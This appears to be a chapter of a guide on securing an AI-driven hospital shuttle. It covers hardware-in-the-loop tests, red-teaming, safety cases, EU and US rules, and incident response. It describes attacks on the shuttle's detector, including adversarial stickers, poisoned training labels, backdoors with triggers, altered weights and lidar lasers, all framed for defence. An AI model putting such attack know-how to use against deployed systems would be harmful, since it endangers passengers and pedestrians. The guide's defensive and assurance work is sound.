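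| Hardware in the loop | The real computers and wiring run on a bench, where a test machine feeds them artificial sensor signals. | Timing, and the effects of forged messages, false updates and flipped bits | What a real camera or lidar would record |
| Closed-track trials | The real shuttle drives towards real signs and foam pedestrians. | Stopping distance and speed at impact | Rare conditions, because there is time for only a few runs |
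| Independent red-teaming | Outsiders attack the whole service in any way they choose, within agreed limits. | Attacks that the manufacturer's engineers didn't think of | Attacks that need more time, skill or money than the team had |

Engineers should check the simulator against reality before trusting it. If the detector finds an ordinary stop sign at 45 m in the simulator but only at 25 m on the campus, the simulated shuttle has more warning than the real one, and attacks will look less dangerous than they are.

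The bench matters because messages in a simulation usually arrive on time. The monitor can stop the shuttle from full speed in 3.7 m, which leaves a margin of 1.3 m under its 5 m limit. If an attacker floods the network and delays the brake command by a quarter of a second, the shuttle travels another 1.4 m, which is more than the margin. Testers can create that delay on the bench without endangering anyone.

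In one of the most useful tests, testers disconnect the detector and send the planner their own object list, such as an empty list, a list that is two seconds old or one that places a pedestrian 3 m to the left of the foam test figure. A sticker, a poisoned label or a flipped weight can do harm only by making the list wrong or late, so this test covers all three without testers having to find the worst sticker. Attacks that also affect the monitor, such as a laser aimed at the lidar, need separate tests.

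The red team should get the detector's weights and design documents, because an attacker may eventually obtain them and the team has only weeks to do what an attacker could do over years. The team also needs a member who understands vehicle hazards, or it may spend its time stealing passwords that have no effect on safety. When an attack succeeds, engineers should add it to the component tests and repeat it on every later version of the detector.

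### Recognising a weak test

A robustness score means little if the testers used only attacks that predate the defence. A good report also describes what the testers tried after the published attacks failed, such as new patterns designed to get past that defence.

Test results given as a percentage of images are another warning sign, because they usually mean that someone tested the model alone, without the tracker, planner and monitor that may correct an error or make it worse.

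Even a test of the complete vehicle can mislead if it reports only the attack's success rate. Suppose an attack hides the stop sign in 8 of 100 camera frames. If the misses are scattered, a tracker that tolerates five misses in a row never loses the sign. If all eight are consecutive, the tracker deletes the sign at the sixth miss and needs four new detections to restore it. The planner then has no sign for 0.6 seconds, during which the shuttle travels 3.3 m. If this happens just as the shuttle should start braking, it stops about 3 m past the line, where a van could hit it. The success rate is 8% in both cases, so a report should also give the physical outcome, such as where the shuttle stopped, how close it came to a person or how fast it was going when it hit the foam figure.

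The report also needs results for the same runs without the attack, because the detector may miss an unaltered sign too.

### Why surviving many attacks doesn't bound the risk

For random failures, engineers can turn a clean record into a limit. If each approach to a pedestrian ends in failure with probability *p*, and the approaches are independent, the chance of no failures in *n* approaches is

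(1 − *p*)*ⁿ*.

If each test run fails independently with probability *p*, the chance of *n* runs without a failure falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*. After 3,000 approaches without a failure, engineers can therefore be 95% confident that *p* is below 1 in 1,000, provided later approaches resemble the tested ones. Twenty track runs without a failure are still compatible with a failure rate of one in seven. To support a target of one failure in a billion hours, engineers would need about 340,000 years of failure-free operation, so even for random failures they rely on more than testing.

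The calculation doesn't measure the risk from an attacker. Suppose there are a million possible sticker patterns and 100 of them make the shuttle run the stop sign. Testers who try 3,000 patterns at random have a 74% chance of finding none that work, and they can then correctly conclude that fewer than one pattern in 1,000 is dangerous. But an attacker searches until one works and then uses it every time, so the failure rate under attack is 100%. The risk depends on whether a working pattern exists and how hard it is to find, and the share of patterns that work is a poor guide to either.

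Repeating a test doesn't help much. Three thousand runs with one sticker are a single trial as far as other stickers are concerned.

Counting red teams instead of stickers gives a valid but weak limit. If five independent teams all fail, the manufacturer can be 95% confident only that a sixth team of the same kind would succeed less than 45% of the time. It would need 59 teams, all failing, to bring that limit below 5%. Real attackers may also have more time or newer tools than the teams did.

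A successful attack, by contrast, is enough to show that the detector is vulnerable. *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* concludes that random testing, red-teaming and other black-box tests of a learned model give "very low confidence", and recommends relying on well-verified guards or diverse backups instead. That seems right for the detector. The red team's failure is still worth recording as evidence of effort, which an analyst can use in the feasibility rating. The record might read, "two machine-learning engineers with the exact weights, a printer and a month found no working pattern".

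### The assurance case

To explain why a shuttle is safe enough to use, engineers need an assurance case as well as test results. An assurance case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe or secure for a stated use. It is called a safety case when it deals only with safety. *Security-Informed Safety* (Bloomfield, Netkachova and Stroud, 2013) lists military systems, offshore oil, rail and nuclear power as fields that require one.

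A safety case consists of claims, evidence and arguments. A claim is a statement that is either true or false, such as "the shuttle stops within 3.7 m from 20 km/h". The evidence for it might be 50 measurements on a track. The argument is the reasoning that connects the evidence to the claim. Here, engineers would have to justify why 50 stops on one dry track are representative of stops on a hospital campus in November. Engineers divide large claims into smaller ones until each has its own evidence, and they often draw the result as a tree.

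Safety cases tend to fail because of wrong assumptions more than wrong calculations. *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* reports that no modern aircraft accident has been caused by a failure to check the software against its specification. The paper traces such accidents to faults in the requirements. For example, before the two fatal Boeing 737 MAX crashes, the designers had not dealt with the danger of a single faulty sensor.

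The paper names complacency and confirmation bias as the main hazards in writing a case. To counter them, it recommends writing doubts into the case as "defeaters", each attached to the claim it threatens. Before the case is finished, someone has to refute every defeater or accept it as a remaining risk. Writers also have to separate what they measured from what they want to conclude. If the red team found no working sticker, for example, the writers still need a further argument to conclude that nobody can hide the sign.

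They should also ask how well the evidence fits the opposite conclusion. Suppose the manufacturer thinks there is a 50% chance that the shuttle has a serious weakness. If a red team would find such a weakness 60% of the time, a search that finds nothing lowers that chance to 29%. If the team would find it only 10% of the time, the same result lowers the chance only to 47%, a drop hardly worth the team's fee. These probabilities are guesses, but to make them the manufacturer has to consider how good the team was.

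### Adding an attacker to an existing safety case

Many products already have a safety case that assumes nobody is trying to break them. Bloomfield, Netkachova and Stroud worked out how to revise such a case instead of starting again, an approach they call security-informed safety:

1. Write the safety case as claims, arguments and evidence.
2. Go through the claims and ask how an attacker could affect each one.
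3. Look for security measures that would support the weakened claims.
4. Check what those measures do to the design, and repeat.

They tried this on the outline of a safety case for a device such as a smart sensor or a drug-infusion pump. The hazards stayed the same, but much of the case had to change. The original case relied on tests of one sample device, so it had to claim that the supply chain delivers an equivalent one. That claim is mostly about quality control, but with security in mind it must also cover the chance that someone might swap the device in transit. The claim that the device will stay safe has to account for attackers getting better each year, which may shorten the time it can remain in use. The evidence also becomes doubtful, because an attacker could corrupt a testing tool so that it leaves out faults it finds.

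Bloomfield and colleagues also expected trouble with the British test for acceptable risk, which requires the risk to be as low as reasonably practicable. To apply it, engineers weigh the cost of a further protection against the harm it would prevent, which is hard to estimate when nobody knows how often the attack would happen.

The shuttle's safety case contains the claim "the monitor stops the vehicle if the detector fails". It rests on six smaller claims.

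| Smaller claim | Evidence in the original case | How an attacker breaks it | What the revised case needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| The lidar measures the distance to anything solid ahead. | The lidar maker's error rates | Aims a laser at the lidar | Ultrasonic sensors connected only to the monitor, and laser tests on the track |
| The monitor brakes when that distance falls below 5 m. | Code review and tests | Changes the 5 m setting, or corrupts the tool that ran the tests | Separate signing keys, a check of the setting at every start, and a second testing tool |
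| The brakes act within 0.2 seconds. | Timing on the bench under normal load | Floods the network | A direct wire to the brakes, and timing during a simulated attack |
| The shuttle then stops within 3.7 m of the measurement. | Stops on a dry track | Waits for a wet day, or makes the path slippery | Stops on a slippery track, and a lower speed when grip is poor |
| Every dangerous detector failure involves something solid in the path. | Hazard analysis | Puts a sticker on the stop sign | A check of the shuttle's position against the map of stop signs |
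| All of this stays true in service. | Maintenance schedule | Disables the monitor quietly, or develops a better laser | A braking test every morning, and a review date for each security claim |

The fifth row shows that the original claim was false even without an attacker, because the emergency-braking channel never checked for stop signs and the detector can miss one by accident. The fourth row shows a smaller gap of the same kind. If a wet road reduces full-force braking from 6 to 4 m/s each second, the shuttle needs 4.97 m to stop, just 3 cm under the limit. Rain is an ordinary hazard that the safety team should have covered anyway, but an attacker can choose to act when the road is wet.

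One defeater remains after the changes. Some laser attacks might hide a pedestrian while leaving the rest of the lidar's data looking normal, and the ultrasonic sensors may not reach far enough to detect the person in time. If they reliably detect a person only within 2 m, the monitor can't stop the shuttle in time from 20 km/h, but it can from 12 km/h, where the shuttle needs 1.6 m to stop. The manufacturer can therefore limit the shuttle to 12 km/h where people often cross, or accept the remaining risk openly and name the person who accepted it.

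The claim also doesn't cover harm caused by stopping. The University of York's *Impact of security on safety*, part of its guidance on autonomous systems, describes an attacker who triggers a vehicle's emergency brake at the centre of a traffic junction. Nobody can completely prevent this kind of attack on the campus, because anyone can throw a box in front of the shuttle. The safety case can instead include the claims that the shuttle enters the delivery road only when the road is clear, and that it can leave at walking pace after a false stop.

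After these changes, the claim might read: "If the detector fails for any reason, the monitor stops the shuttle before it hits a solid object or passes a mapped stop line, unless someone has opened the vehicle or is using a laser we can't detect." A reviewer can check this claim, though it is less reassuring than the original.

### One combined case or two linked cases

Bloomfield, Netkachova and Stroud divide the claim that a system is "safe and secure" into safety issues, security issues and issues that are both. For the shuttle, worn brake pads are a safety issue, a leaked passenger list is a security issue, and an altered 5 m limit is both.

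A combined case covers both safety and security in a single argument. This makes conflicts easier to notice, because a security measure that delays a message appears beside the claim about braking time. But every security patch means reopening a document that safety reviewers have already approved. Anyone who needs to read about the brakes can also read a list of the shuttle's weaknesses, and Bloomfield and colleagues warn that even ordinary product details can help an attacker.

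With linked cases, each team maintains its own argument, and the safety case refers to the security case for the shared claims. The danger is that a reference becomes an unchecked assumption, which was Ladkin's objection to the security environment. Each shared claim should therefore come with a short agreement. For the 5 m limit, it might contain the following:

- **Claim:** nobody can change the limit without opening the vehicle.
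- **Attackers covered:** outsiders, and employees acting alone.
- **Evidence:** a red-team report and an inspection of the wiring.
- **Expiry:** 12 months, or sooner if the monitor's software changes.
- **If the claim fails:** the shuttle runs at 5 km/h until the security team restores it.

Nobody seems to have compared linked safety and security cases with a single combined case on similar products. Linked cases fit a manufacturer with separate safety and security teams, because security evidence can change every month without forcing a full safety review. A start-up with one team should write a combined case, since it would gain little from keeping two documents consistent. Either way, the hospital should get a short statement of the conditions it has to meet, such as checking the signs for stickers every morning.

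### Guidance for autonomous and AI systems

A safety case can also focus too much on the AI component. The University of York guidance points out that the other parts of the system are still open to attack. A vehicle can crash into an obstacle that its lidar detected correctly if someone falsifies the data that set its target speed. Bloomfield, Butler and colleagues apply the approach to a smart device in *Security-Informed Safety*, a later paper with the same main title. They call a safety demonstration "incomplete and unconvincing" if it ignores security.

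Recent research on AI safety cases has concentrated on large general-purpose models. In *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) explain why traditional safety cases fit these models poorly. Developers discover what a model can do after training it, rather than specifying it beforehand. Testers often have no agreed right answers, so they have to compare the model with whatever it replaces. An outside supplier may also update the model without telling the firm that uses it, so the evidence is about a version that no longer exists. The paper offers reusable templates for claims, arguments and evidence, and recommends connecting the safety case to live measurements so that it changes with the system.

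Only some of this applies to the shuttle, because its detector has a narrow job, people have labelled the right answers, and the weights stay fixed between updates. The warning about other companies' updates applies if the manufacturer builds each new detector on someone else's pretrained model. The advice to keep the safety case current also applies, since each new detector makes the old attack results out of date.

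Safety comparisons need more care when there is an attacker. Suppose the shuttle has half as many collisions per kilometre as the human-driven minibus it replaces. That supports a claim about safety in normal operation, but not about safety against a sticker that disrupts every shuttle and no human driver. To support a claim about safety under attack, the comparison would have to include such attacks.

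Lee and colleagues demonstrate their method on a system that evaluates bids for government contracts. The example shows that the templates can organise an argument, but not that the resulting case would reveal a physical hazard.

### What the law requires before sale

A manufacturer may have to prove some of this by law. The table gives the position in early December 2026.

| Rule | Applies to | Applies from | Does it name attacks on AI? |
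|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 15 | High-risk AI, including AI in many medical devices | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the use | Yes |
| EU Machinery Regulation | Industrial robots and other machines | 20 January 2027 | No, but AI requirements must follow by 2 August 2028 |
| UN Regulation 155 | Cars, vans, buses and trucks | Already applies; in the EU, to all new vehicles since July 2024 | No |
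| Section 524B of the US Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act | Medical devices with software that can connect to the internet | 29 March 2023 | No, but draft guidance does |

Article 15 of the AI Act, the most specific of these rules, requires high-risk AI systems to resist attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter their use, outputs or performance. The European Commission's *Article 15* page lists the attacks that protections must address "where appropriate": poisoned training data, poisoned pretrained components, inputs designed to cause a mistake, attacks on confidentiality and flaws in the model. The Act's documentation rules also require test reports and a description of the security measures.

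The wording of Article 15 leaves gaps. "Unauthorised third parties" fits a stranger with a sticker better than an employee who is allowed to change labels or an owner who hangs a weight on the steering wheel. A separate paragraph covers errors and faults, so which paragraph applies to a sticker on a stop sign depends on whether someone put it there maliciously. Article 15 also sets no thresholds for accuracy or robustness, and leaves the Commission to encourage benchmarks and ways of measuring both. Nolte et al., in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), find shortcomings in these provisions and try to connect their legal terms with those of machine-learning research.

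These duties were due to apply from August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted in July, postponed them because standards and national authorities weren't ready. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act itself, which include safety components in water and power supply. They apply from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already have their own EU safety law, such as medical devices. The Commission may still limit the duties where a product's own safety law protects people equally well.

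The delay lasts longer for existing designs. If a company lawfully sells one unit of a model before the deadline, it can keep selling new units of that model afterwards without meeting the new duties, as long as the design doesn't change significantly. A scanner whose AI component nobody has tested against altered images could therefore remain on sale after August 2028.

Article 15 doesn't apply directly to motor vehicles, and the July regulation stopped it applying directly to machinery too. For these products, lawmakers have to add the AI Act's requirements to the rules for each sector.

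The European Union's Machinery Regulation requires makers to protect safety-critical software and data against "accidental or intentional corruption". Machines must be able to show which safety software they are running and must record changes to it. Their control systems must withstand "reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts from third parties" that could lead to a hazardous situation. The regulation applies from 20 January 2027, according to IBF Solutions, a machine-safety consultancy. This is a corrected date, six days later than the one originally printed.

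Falsified weights clearly count as corrupted data. A sticker corrupts nothing inside the machine, but placing one is a malicious attempt that can lead to a hazard, so the rule on control systems seems to cover it. The manufacturer would still have to decide for itself what evidence is enough. The Commission must add requirements that reflect those of the AI Act, including Article 15, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. Robot makers may therefore have only the general wording to follow for about a year and a half.

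The shuttle probably falls under this regulation, because EU approval rules for motor vehicles cover those designed to go faster than 25 km/h and the shuttle is built for 20 km/h. The regulation allows the remote supervisor of an autonomous mobile machine only to stop it, start it or move it to a safe position, and only while the supervisor can see its surroundings and its protective devices work. The machine must carry out its safety functions by itself even when the supervisor gives an order. An intruder who steals the supervisor's account should therefore be unable to drive the shuttle into a pedestrian.

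**Road vehicles.** A faster shuttle for public roads would need approval under UN Regulation 155. The manufacturer must first show an approval authority that it has a working system for managing cybersecurity. For each vehicle type, it must then assess the risks exhaustively, protect against them and test the protections before approval. The regulation's list of threats includes forged updates and false satellite-positioning signals, but not poisoned training data or patterns that deceive a camera. An authority could still ask about these, because an exhaustive assessment should include them, but a manufacturer that leaves them out of its assessment may not have to produce any evidence on them.

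**Medical devices in the United States.** Section 524B, which took effect on 29 March 2023 according to the trade magazine 24x7, requires companies to submit cybersecurity information before they sell a connected device. The industry guide MedDeviceGuide says makers must have processes that give reasonable assurance of security and must supply a list of the device's software components. Failing to comply is a prohibited act. The FDA's *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (2026), issued on 3 February, gives nonbinding recommendations for preparing the submission.

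The AI-specific advice is in a different document, the FDA's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025). The threats it names include data poisoning and model theft, according to the law firm Hunton's *FDA Issues Draft Guidance on Managing Cybersecurity Risks Affecting AI-Enabled Devices*. The security company Blue Goat Cyber reports that the guidance was still a draft in late October 2026.

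FDA reviewers already ask about these attacks. Hogan Lovells' *FDA's Evolving Cybersecurity Expectations for AI/ML submissions* describes a "dramatic increase" in questions about topics like data poisoning, even for products whose only connection is a USB port. The law firm has a commercial interest because it sells advice on such submissions, but it also sees the questions its clients receive.

The later European dates give manufacturers less time than they seem to. A company can run new sticker tests in 2028, but it can't go back and record who labelled a picture in 2026 or what the file's hash was then. If the shuttle's manufacturer expects to need evidence that its training data wasn't poisoned, it has to start keeping those records now, for the data it is collecting.

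## Detecting attacks in service and responding to them

One morning, the shuttle's monitor applies the brakes at the delivery road because the shuttle is approaching a mapped stop line too fast. The detector has not reported a stop sign. Nobody is hurt, but the staff don't know whether the camera's lens is dirty or someone has put a sticker on the sign.

Xue, Zhao and Ding (2025) point out in *Dual Detection Framework for Faults and Integrity Attacks in Cyber-Physical Control Systems* that faults and attacks need different remedies, and that confusing them can add to the damage. Technicians who mistake the sticker for a dirty lens will clean the camera and send the shuttle back to the same crossing. They may take all 40 shuttles out of service if they mistake a dirty lens for an attack.

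### Telling an attack from a fault

*Safety and security co-design with application to medical device industry* (Filippini and Simensen, 2025) describes a system for treating eye cancer with a proton beam. A radiotherapist watches a live picture of the patient's eye and stops the beam if the eye moves. If the picture freezes or arrives late, the beam may damage healthy tissue. A network fault or an attacker who floods the network can delay the picture. The software checks the time stamp on each picture, but an attacker who tampers with the computers' clocks could make an old picture pass as new. The clock service can also fail by itself, so checking the clocks would be useful even without an attacker.

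For the shuttle, the time and place of the errors give the first clues.

| Cause of the missed sign | Where and when it happens | What the records show |
|---|---|---|
| Dirty or failing camera | One shuttle, at every sign | The same blur or stripe in every picture |
| Unusual scene, such as low sun | Every shuttle, at the same hour | Glare in the pictures, and normal results at other hours |
| Gradual change, such as a growing hedge | More misses each week | Older pictures of the place look different |
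| Sticker on the sign | Every shuttle, at one sign, from one day on | An unfamiliar pattern. If an engineer paints over it in a saved picture, the detector finds the sign again. |
| Weights altered on the vehicle | One shuttle, in ordinary scenes | The weights in memory have the wrong hash, and an unaltered detector finds the sign in the same picture. |
| Backdoor from training | Every shuttle with that release, when the trigger is present | The hash is correct, but a detector with a different training history finds the sign. |
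| Object list altered after it leaves the detector | One shuttle, when an intruder chooses | The detector's log includes the sign, but the planner's doesn't. |

Gradual loss of accuracy is the hardest to interpret, because the conditions a model operates in keep changing. *Tracing Distribution Shifts with Causal System Maps* (2025) suggests asking which subsystem the change came from, which team should deal with it, and whether a natural change could explain it. If missed detections rise every November, shorter days are a likely explanation. But an attacker who poisons the training data a little at a time could produce a similar pattern, so a plausible natural cause does not rule out an attack.

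As with the student's band sticker, the records also can't reveal intent.

### What to record

Engineers need five kinds of record to fill in that table:

- **Raw inputs,** the pictures and scans before any processing, let them run the same scene again.
- **The model's version and hash** identify the detector that was running. The shuttle should compute the hash from the weights in memory, because the stored file may still be correct after a bit flip.
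- **Outputs** include the detector's object list and the list that the planner received.
- **Monitor decisions** show when the monitor overruled the planner, and why.
- **Access logs** show who changed a setting, installed an update or sent a command. CISA and its partners advise giving the AI its own identity in these logs, so that investigators can tell its actions from those of a person or another machine.

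Records from different points in the system are most useful when compared. In *Differentiation Between Faults and Cyberattacks*, Ahsan, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied systems that manage solar panels, batteries and other small energy sources. They compared each measurement at the device with the values in the network message and the application's log. In one case, the device had measured about 1,157,000, but the message and the log both contained about 1,430,000, so someone had changed the value on the way. If all three records had contained the same abnormal value, a physical fault would have been more likely.

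An attacker can exploit this reasoning. In another of the five cases, a real fault had produced an abnormal reading, and an attacker slightly changed the value in the message. The analyst then blamed the whole failure on false data and missed the fault. The comparison also wouldn't detect a sticker on a sign. The camera would accurately record the sign with the sticker on it, and every record would agree, so someone has to look at the picture.

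If each raw picture is 2 megabytes, the shuttle records 72 gigabytes an hour. It could keep the last minute in temporary storage and save it permanently whenever the monitor acts or two sources disagree. That alone would lose evidence of attacks nobody noticed at the time. Keeping one picture a second for a week as well would take about 600 gigabytes if the shuttle runs 12 hours a day.

Many operators lack such records. Lee (2026), in *Critical infrastructure is racing to adopt AI. Why visibility must come first*, writes that too many industrial organisations can't establish what happened in an incident, and that AI will make this harder. Lee reports that organisations with comprehensive monitoring contained ransomware in an average of five days, compared with an industry average of 42. Lee heads Dragos, which sells such monitoring. Well-monitored companies may also be better prepared in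 other ways, which could explain part of the difference.

### The false-alarm problem

Suppose the manufacturer adds a program that checks every camera picture for signs of an attack and wrongly flags 1% of normal pictures. At ten pictures a second, it checks 36,000 pictures an hour and raises 360 false alarms.

False alarms tend to come in bursts because successive pictures are nearly identical. Sunlight on a puddle that causes a false alarm in one frame is usually still there in the next. This limits the benefit of waiting for three alarms in a row before responding. If the errors were independent, three in a row would have a probability of 0.01³, or one in a million, which works out at one false alarm every 28 hours. Suppose instead that after one false alarm, the next frame has a 90% chance of producing another. The 360 false alarms an hour then come in about 36 bursts, 81% of which last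 at least three frames, so the rule leaves about 29 alarms an hour. Waiting for ten in a row still leaves about 14, and it delays the response by 0.9 seconds, during which the shuttle travels 5 m.

Even at one false alarm every 28 operating hours, forty shuttles that each run 12 hours a day would produce about 17 false alarms a day. If a real attack occurred once a month, staff would see about 500 false alarms for each true one. For this reason, CISA and its partners advise operators to compare false positives with the base rate of true positives. They also warn that alarm errors distract operators and cause unnecessary downtime.

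A second source of evidence helps more than extra frames if its errors have different causes. Suppose the shuttle acts only when its map of signs also contradicts the detector, and the map is wrong 1% of the time for unrelated reasons. The 29 alarms an hour then fall to about one every three and a half hours. The shuttle can respond to those by slowing down and saving its pictures, which does little harm if the alarm is false.

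Waiting for consecutive alarms before responding also gives some attacks time to work. A brief wait is reasonable for stop signs, because an attack usually has to hide the sign over several frames, as *AdROD* (2026) notes. But in *AD²* (2026), Sahu, Hazra and colleagues disrupted a simulated car by blurring only one frame in 11, or about two a second. The car's driving score, which combines distance covered with penalties for collisions and violations, fell from 100 to 36. A rule that requires consecutive alarms would never have triggered a response. The score of a second driving program, which had its own safety controller, fell only from 74 to 70.

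Sahu and colleagues also compared their attack detector with several existing ones on images from the simulator. The most accurate existing detector wrongly flagged 2.5% of normal samples, which would mean 900 false alarms an hour on the shuttle. Their detector made no errors on 4,450 samples, 1,780 of them normal. By the calculation engineers use for failure-free test runs, this result is compatible with a false-positive rate as high as 0.17%, or about 60 false alarms an hour. The real uncertainty is greater, because the samples came from one simulated route, the detector was tested on the same three kinds of attack it had trained on, and the attackers didn't know about it.

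*That Person Moves Like A Car* describes a check on whether an object's movement fits its label. On real and simulated data, the check caught 99% of attacks designed to get past it, with a false-positive rate of 5%. If it makes one decision for each of the 200 pedestrians the shuttle approaches in a day, that rate means ten false alarms a day, which is far more manageable than if the rate applied to every frame. But the check needs an object to follow, so it can't detect an attack that hides a stop sign completely.

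### Who decides during an incident

Staff have to respond to an incident before they know its cause. The manufacturer should settle beforehand who makes each decision, because the safety team may want to keep a function running while the security team wants to disconnect it.

| Step | Who decides | What the other team can do |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Reach a safe state | The monitor, then the remote operator under the safety team's rules | Security can advise but not delay it. |
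| 2. Preserve evidence | Security | Safety can cut this short if someone is in danger. |
| 3. Check the rest of the fleet | Both teams together | If they disagree after 30 minutes, they treat every shuttle as affected. |
| 4. Contain the problem | Security decides what to disconnect, and safety decides when | Either can ask the chief engineer to decide. |
| 5. Restore a known good model | Security confirms where it came from, and safety confirms that it is fit for use | Either can refuse. |
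| 6. Return to service | Safety | Security can refuse while the attacker's way in is still open. |

**Preserving evidence.** Restarting the computer, which may be a technician's first instinct, would erase a flipped bit. Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026), in *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access*, recommend collecting the evidence that disappears fastest first. On the shuttle, that means the weights in memory, then the last minute of pictures, the logs, and finally the stored model and its training records. They consider recovering a graphics processor's memory largely aspirational unless someone prepared for it before the incident. The manufacturer should therefore build in a command that copies the 200 megabytes of weights before shutdown.

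Dehghantanha and Homayoun also point out that the party that first notices harm often can't get the evidence that best explains it. The hospital sees the shuttle miss the sign, but the manufacturer holds the weights, and another company may hold the data behind a pretrained model. Contracts should provide for access in advance. The paper also calls for a verifiable, time-stamped link between each observed behaviour and the exact model version that produced it, because a supplier may update the model before anyone investigates. Nobody has yet tested its procedure on a set of real investigations.

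**Checking the fleet.** Engineers can compare the hashes on all 40 shuttles and run the saved picture through another shuttle's detector. If an unaltered detector also misses the sign, the problem is in the sign or the release, and every shuttle that uses the route or the release needs protection.

Suppose the security team finds an unknown login and wants to cut every shuttle's wireless link at once. The safety team objects that this would stop the remote operator from helping trapped passengers. A workable rule is that the safety team controls the timing while a shuttle is moving or has people on board, and the security team takes over once the shuttle is parked and empty. The shuttles could drive to the next stop at 5 km/h, let everyone out and then disconnect. If the intruder can already command the motors, waiting is more dangerous, and each shuttle should stop immediately. For a ventilator,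 the safety team would keep control until the patient was on another machine.

**Restoring the model.** The team has to go back to a version from before the suspect data or the intrusion. The previous release may not be safe, since it may have been trained on the same poisoned pictures. The shuttles reject older releases, so the manufacturer has to sign the old weights again under a new version number. It should then run one shuttle with a staff member on board before returning the others to service.

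### Patching without losing the safety evidence

Suppose the cause was a sticker. The hospital removes it, but someone could apply another, so the manufacturer retrains the detector on pictures of similar patterns. The new weights may make it worse at finding pedestrians in the rain, and the test results in the safety case were obtained with the old weights. Filippini and Simensen expect any change in a medical device or its surroundings to trigger a new risk assessment. The known weakness remains open while the new weights are tested.

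Full re-approval gives the strongest evidence and suits changes to the monitor, the type of model or the shuttle's permitted uses. If re-approval takes 12 weeks, a shuttle that stays in service passes the stop sign 3,360 more times with the weakness still present.

**A pre-agreed change plan** allows part of the review to happen before an incident. The FDA accepts such plans for medical devices that contain AI. The maker describes the changes it expects to make, how it will develop and test them, and their benefits and risks. Once the FDA authorises the plan, the maker can make those changes without a new submission, provided it follows the plan. The EU's AI Act has a similar provision for changes that the maker specified in its original assessment.

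The shuttle's plan might allow retraining on newly discovered sticker patterns if the sensors, the object types and the monitor stay the same. It could require 3,000 recorded approaches to ordinary signs without a miss, which would support a miss rate below 1 in 1,000. If each approach takes ten seconds, a computer could replay them all overnight. The plan would also need tests with pedestrians and a few runs on the track. The plan's weakness is that nobody can describe every future attack in advance. An attacker might also provoke retraining to get poisoned pictures into the training data, so the new data need the same checks as the original set.

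**Temporary restrictions** can start the same day and do not change the model's weights. The shuttle could avoid the delivery road, run at 12 km/h or carry an attendant with a stop button. These measures reduce the service and work only if people follow them, and they can easily become permanent if nobody sets an end date.

In the sticker example, the manufacturer should restrict the route at once and use the change plan to release a new detector within days or weeks. If the fix falls outside the plan, the restriction should stay until full re-approval. If the safety case relies mainly on an independent monitor, a new detector affects less of the evidence, which is another reason to keep the monitor and detector separate.

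### Reporting duties and deadlines

Different laws cover cyberattacks and injuries, so one event may require several reports. The main deadlines as of late 2026 are below, and are generally counted from when the organisation becomes aware of the event.

| Rule | Who reports what | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| EU Cyber Resilience Act, reporting duties since 11 September 2026 | Makers of connected products: vulnerabilities that attackers are exploiting, and severe security incidents | Warning in 24 hours and details in 72, then a final report 14 days after a fix, or a month after the details for an incident |
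| EU NIS2 Directive | Operators of essential services, including many hospitals: significant incidents | Warning in 24 hours, details in 72, final report a month later |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Makers of high-risk AI: serious incidents | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for serious disruption of critical infrastructure |
| EU Medical Device Regulation | Device makers: serious incidents | 15 days; 10 for a death or unexpected serious decline in health; 2 for a serious public health threat |
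| US medical device reporting rules | Device makers: deaths, serious injuries and malfunctions that could cause them | 30 days; 5 working days if urgent action is needed to prevent substantial harm |
| US order on automated-vehicle crashes, as amended in June 2025 | Makers and operators: the more serious crashes | 5 days |
| UN Regulation 155 | Vehicle makers: results of monitoring for attacks | At least once a year |

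The AI Act's deadlines apply only to high-risk systems, so they should start to matter in practice when the postponed rules for those systems take effect in December 2027 or August 2028. According to Dehghantanha and Homayoun, high-risk systems must record events automatically, companies must keep the logs, and a company that uses such a system must tell its maker about a serious incident. Article 73 also bars makers from altering the system in ways that could affect a later investigation until they have told the authorities. A maker that overwrites a faulty model before telling them could therefore break the law as well as lose evidence.

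A 24-hour deadline will often pass before anyone knows the cause, so the manufacturer should send a first report with what it knows and correct it later. The sticker attack may not have to be reported, because the monitor stopped the shuttle before anyone was injured and nobody broke into a computer. It arguably exploited a vulnerability under the Cyber Resilience Act, but the case isn't clear. Either way, the manufacturer should warn other sites that use the same detector.

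### Whether people can take over

CISA and its partners advise operators to include ways of bypassing or replacing an AI system in their incident plans, but evidence from industry suggests that many organisations don't know whether they could work by hand for long. The OT Cyber Coalition's *The Missing Pillar of AI Security*, published on 17 November 2026 after four roundtables with nearly 70 participants, argues that keeping essential services running should be a central aim of US policy on AI security. According to The IT Nerd's *New report urges stronger OT security as AI-powered attacks threaten critical infrastructure* (2026), the report cites a survey by the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, in which only 15% of respondents said their organisations could fully sustain manual operation for more than 48 hours.

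*CISOs say OT will survive a cyberattack* (Zorz, 2026) describes a SANS survey of 696 people who work with industrial systems. In that survey, 34% said they were partly capable of safe manual production beyond 48 hours, and 40% didn't know. In a separate, smaller survey, all the security leaders expected their plants to keep running if attackers took over the company's ordinary computer network, and 62% expected to manage temporarily on manual controls. The two groups answered different questions, and a plant could run by hand for a day but not for more than 48 hours. Still, the fact that 40% didn't know suggests that many of these plans have never been tested realistically.

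The survey covered the loss of central control systems in general, so it doesn't measure how well people would cope without an AI component, but some of its findings still apply. Leaders said that plant managers and front-line staff had to attend only 58% of their exercises, compared with 83% for ordinary IT security staff. 68% of respondents said that losing one or two experienced employees would delay the response or create a severe operational risk. SANS also reports that organisations whose engineers and operators join or lead exercises are almost twice as likely to show real engineering readiness, although well-run organisations may be more likely both to involve these staff and to be ready.

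John Strand, who owns a security company, told The IT Nerd that some old industrial systems can't be isolated from the network without serious operational problems. Operators of these systems may be unable to follow the instruction to disconnect and work by hand.

The hospital can find out how well it copes without its 40 shuttles by parking them all for one morning every three months. If the shuttles normally carry 600 passengers in a morning and the spare minibuses can carry 200, staff have to decide beforehand who rides, starting with patients who can't walk to their appointments. They will also find out whether enough people still have the right licence to drive the minibuses.
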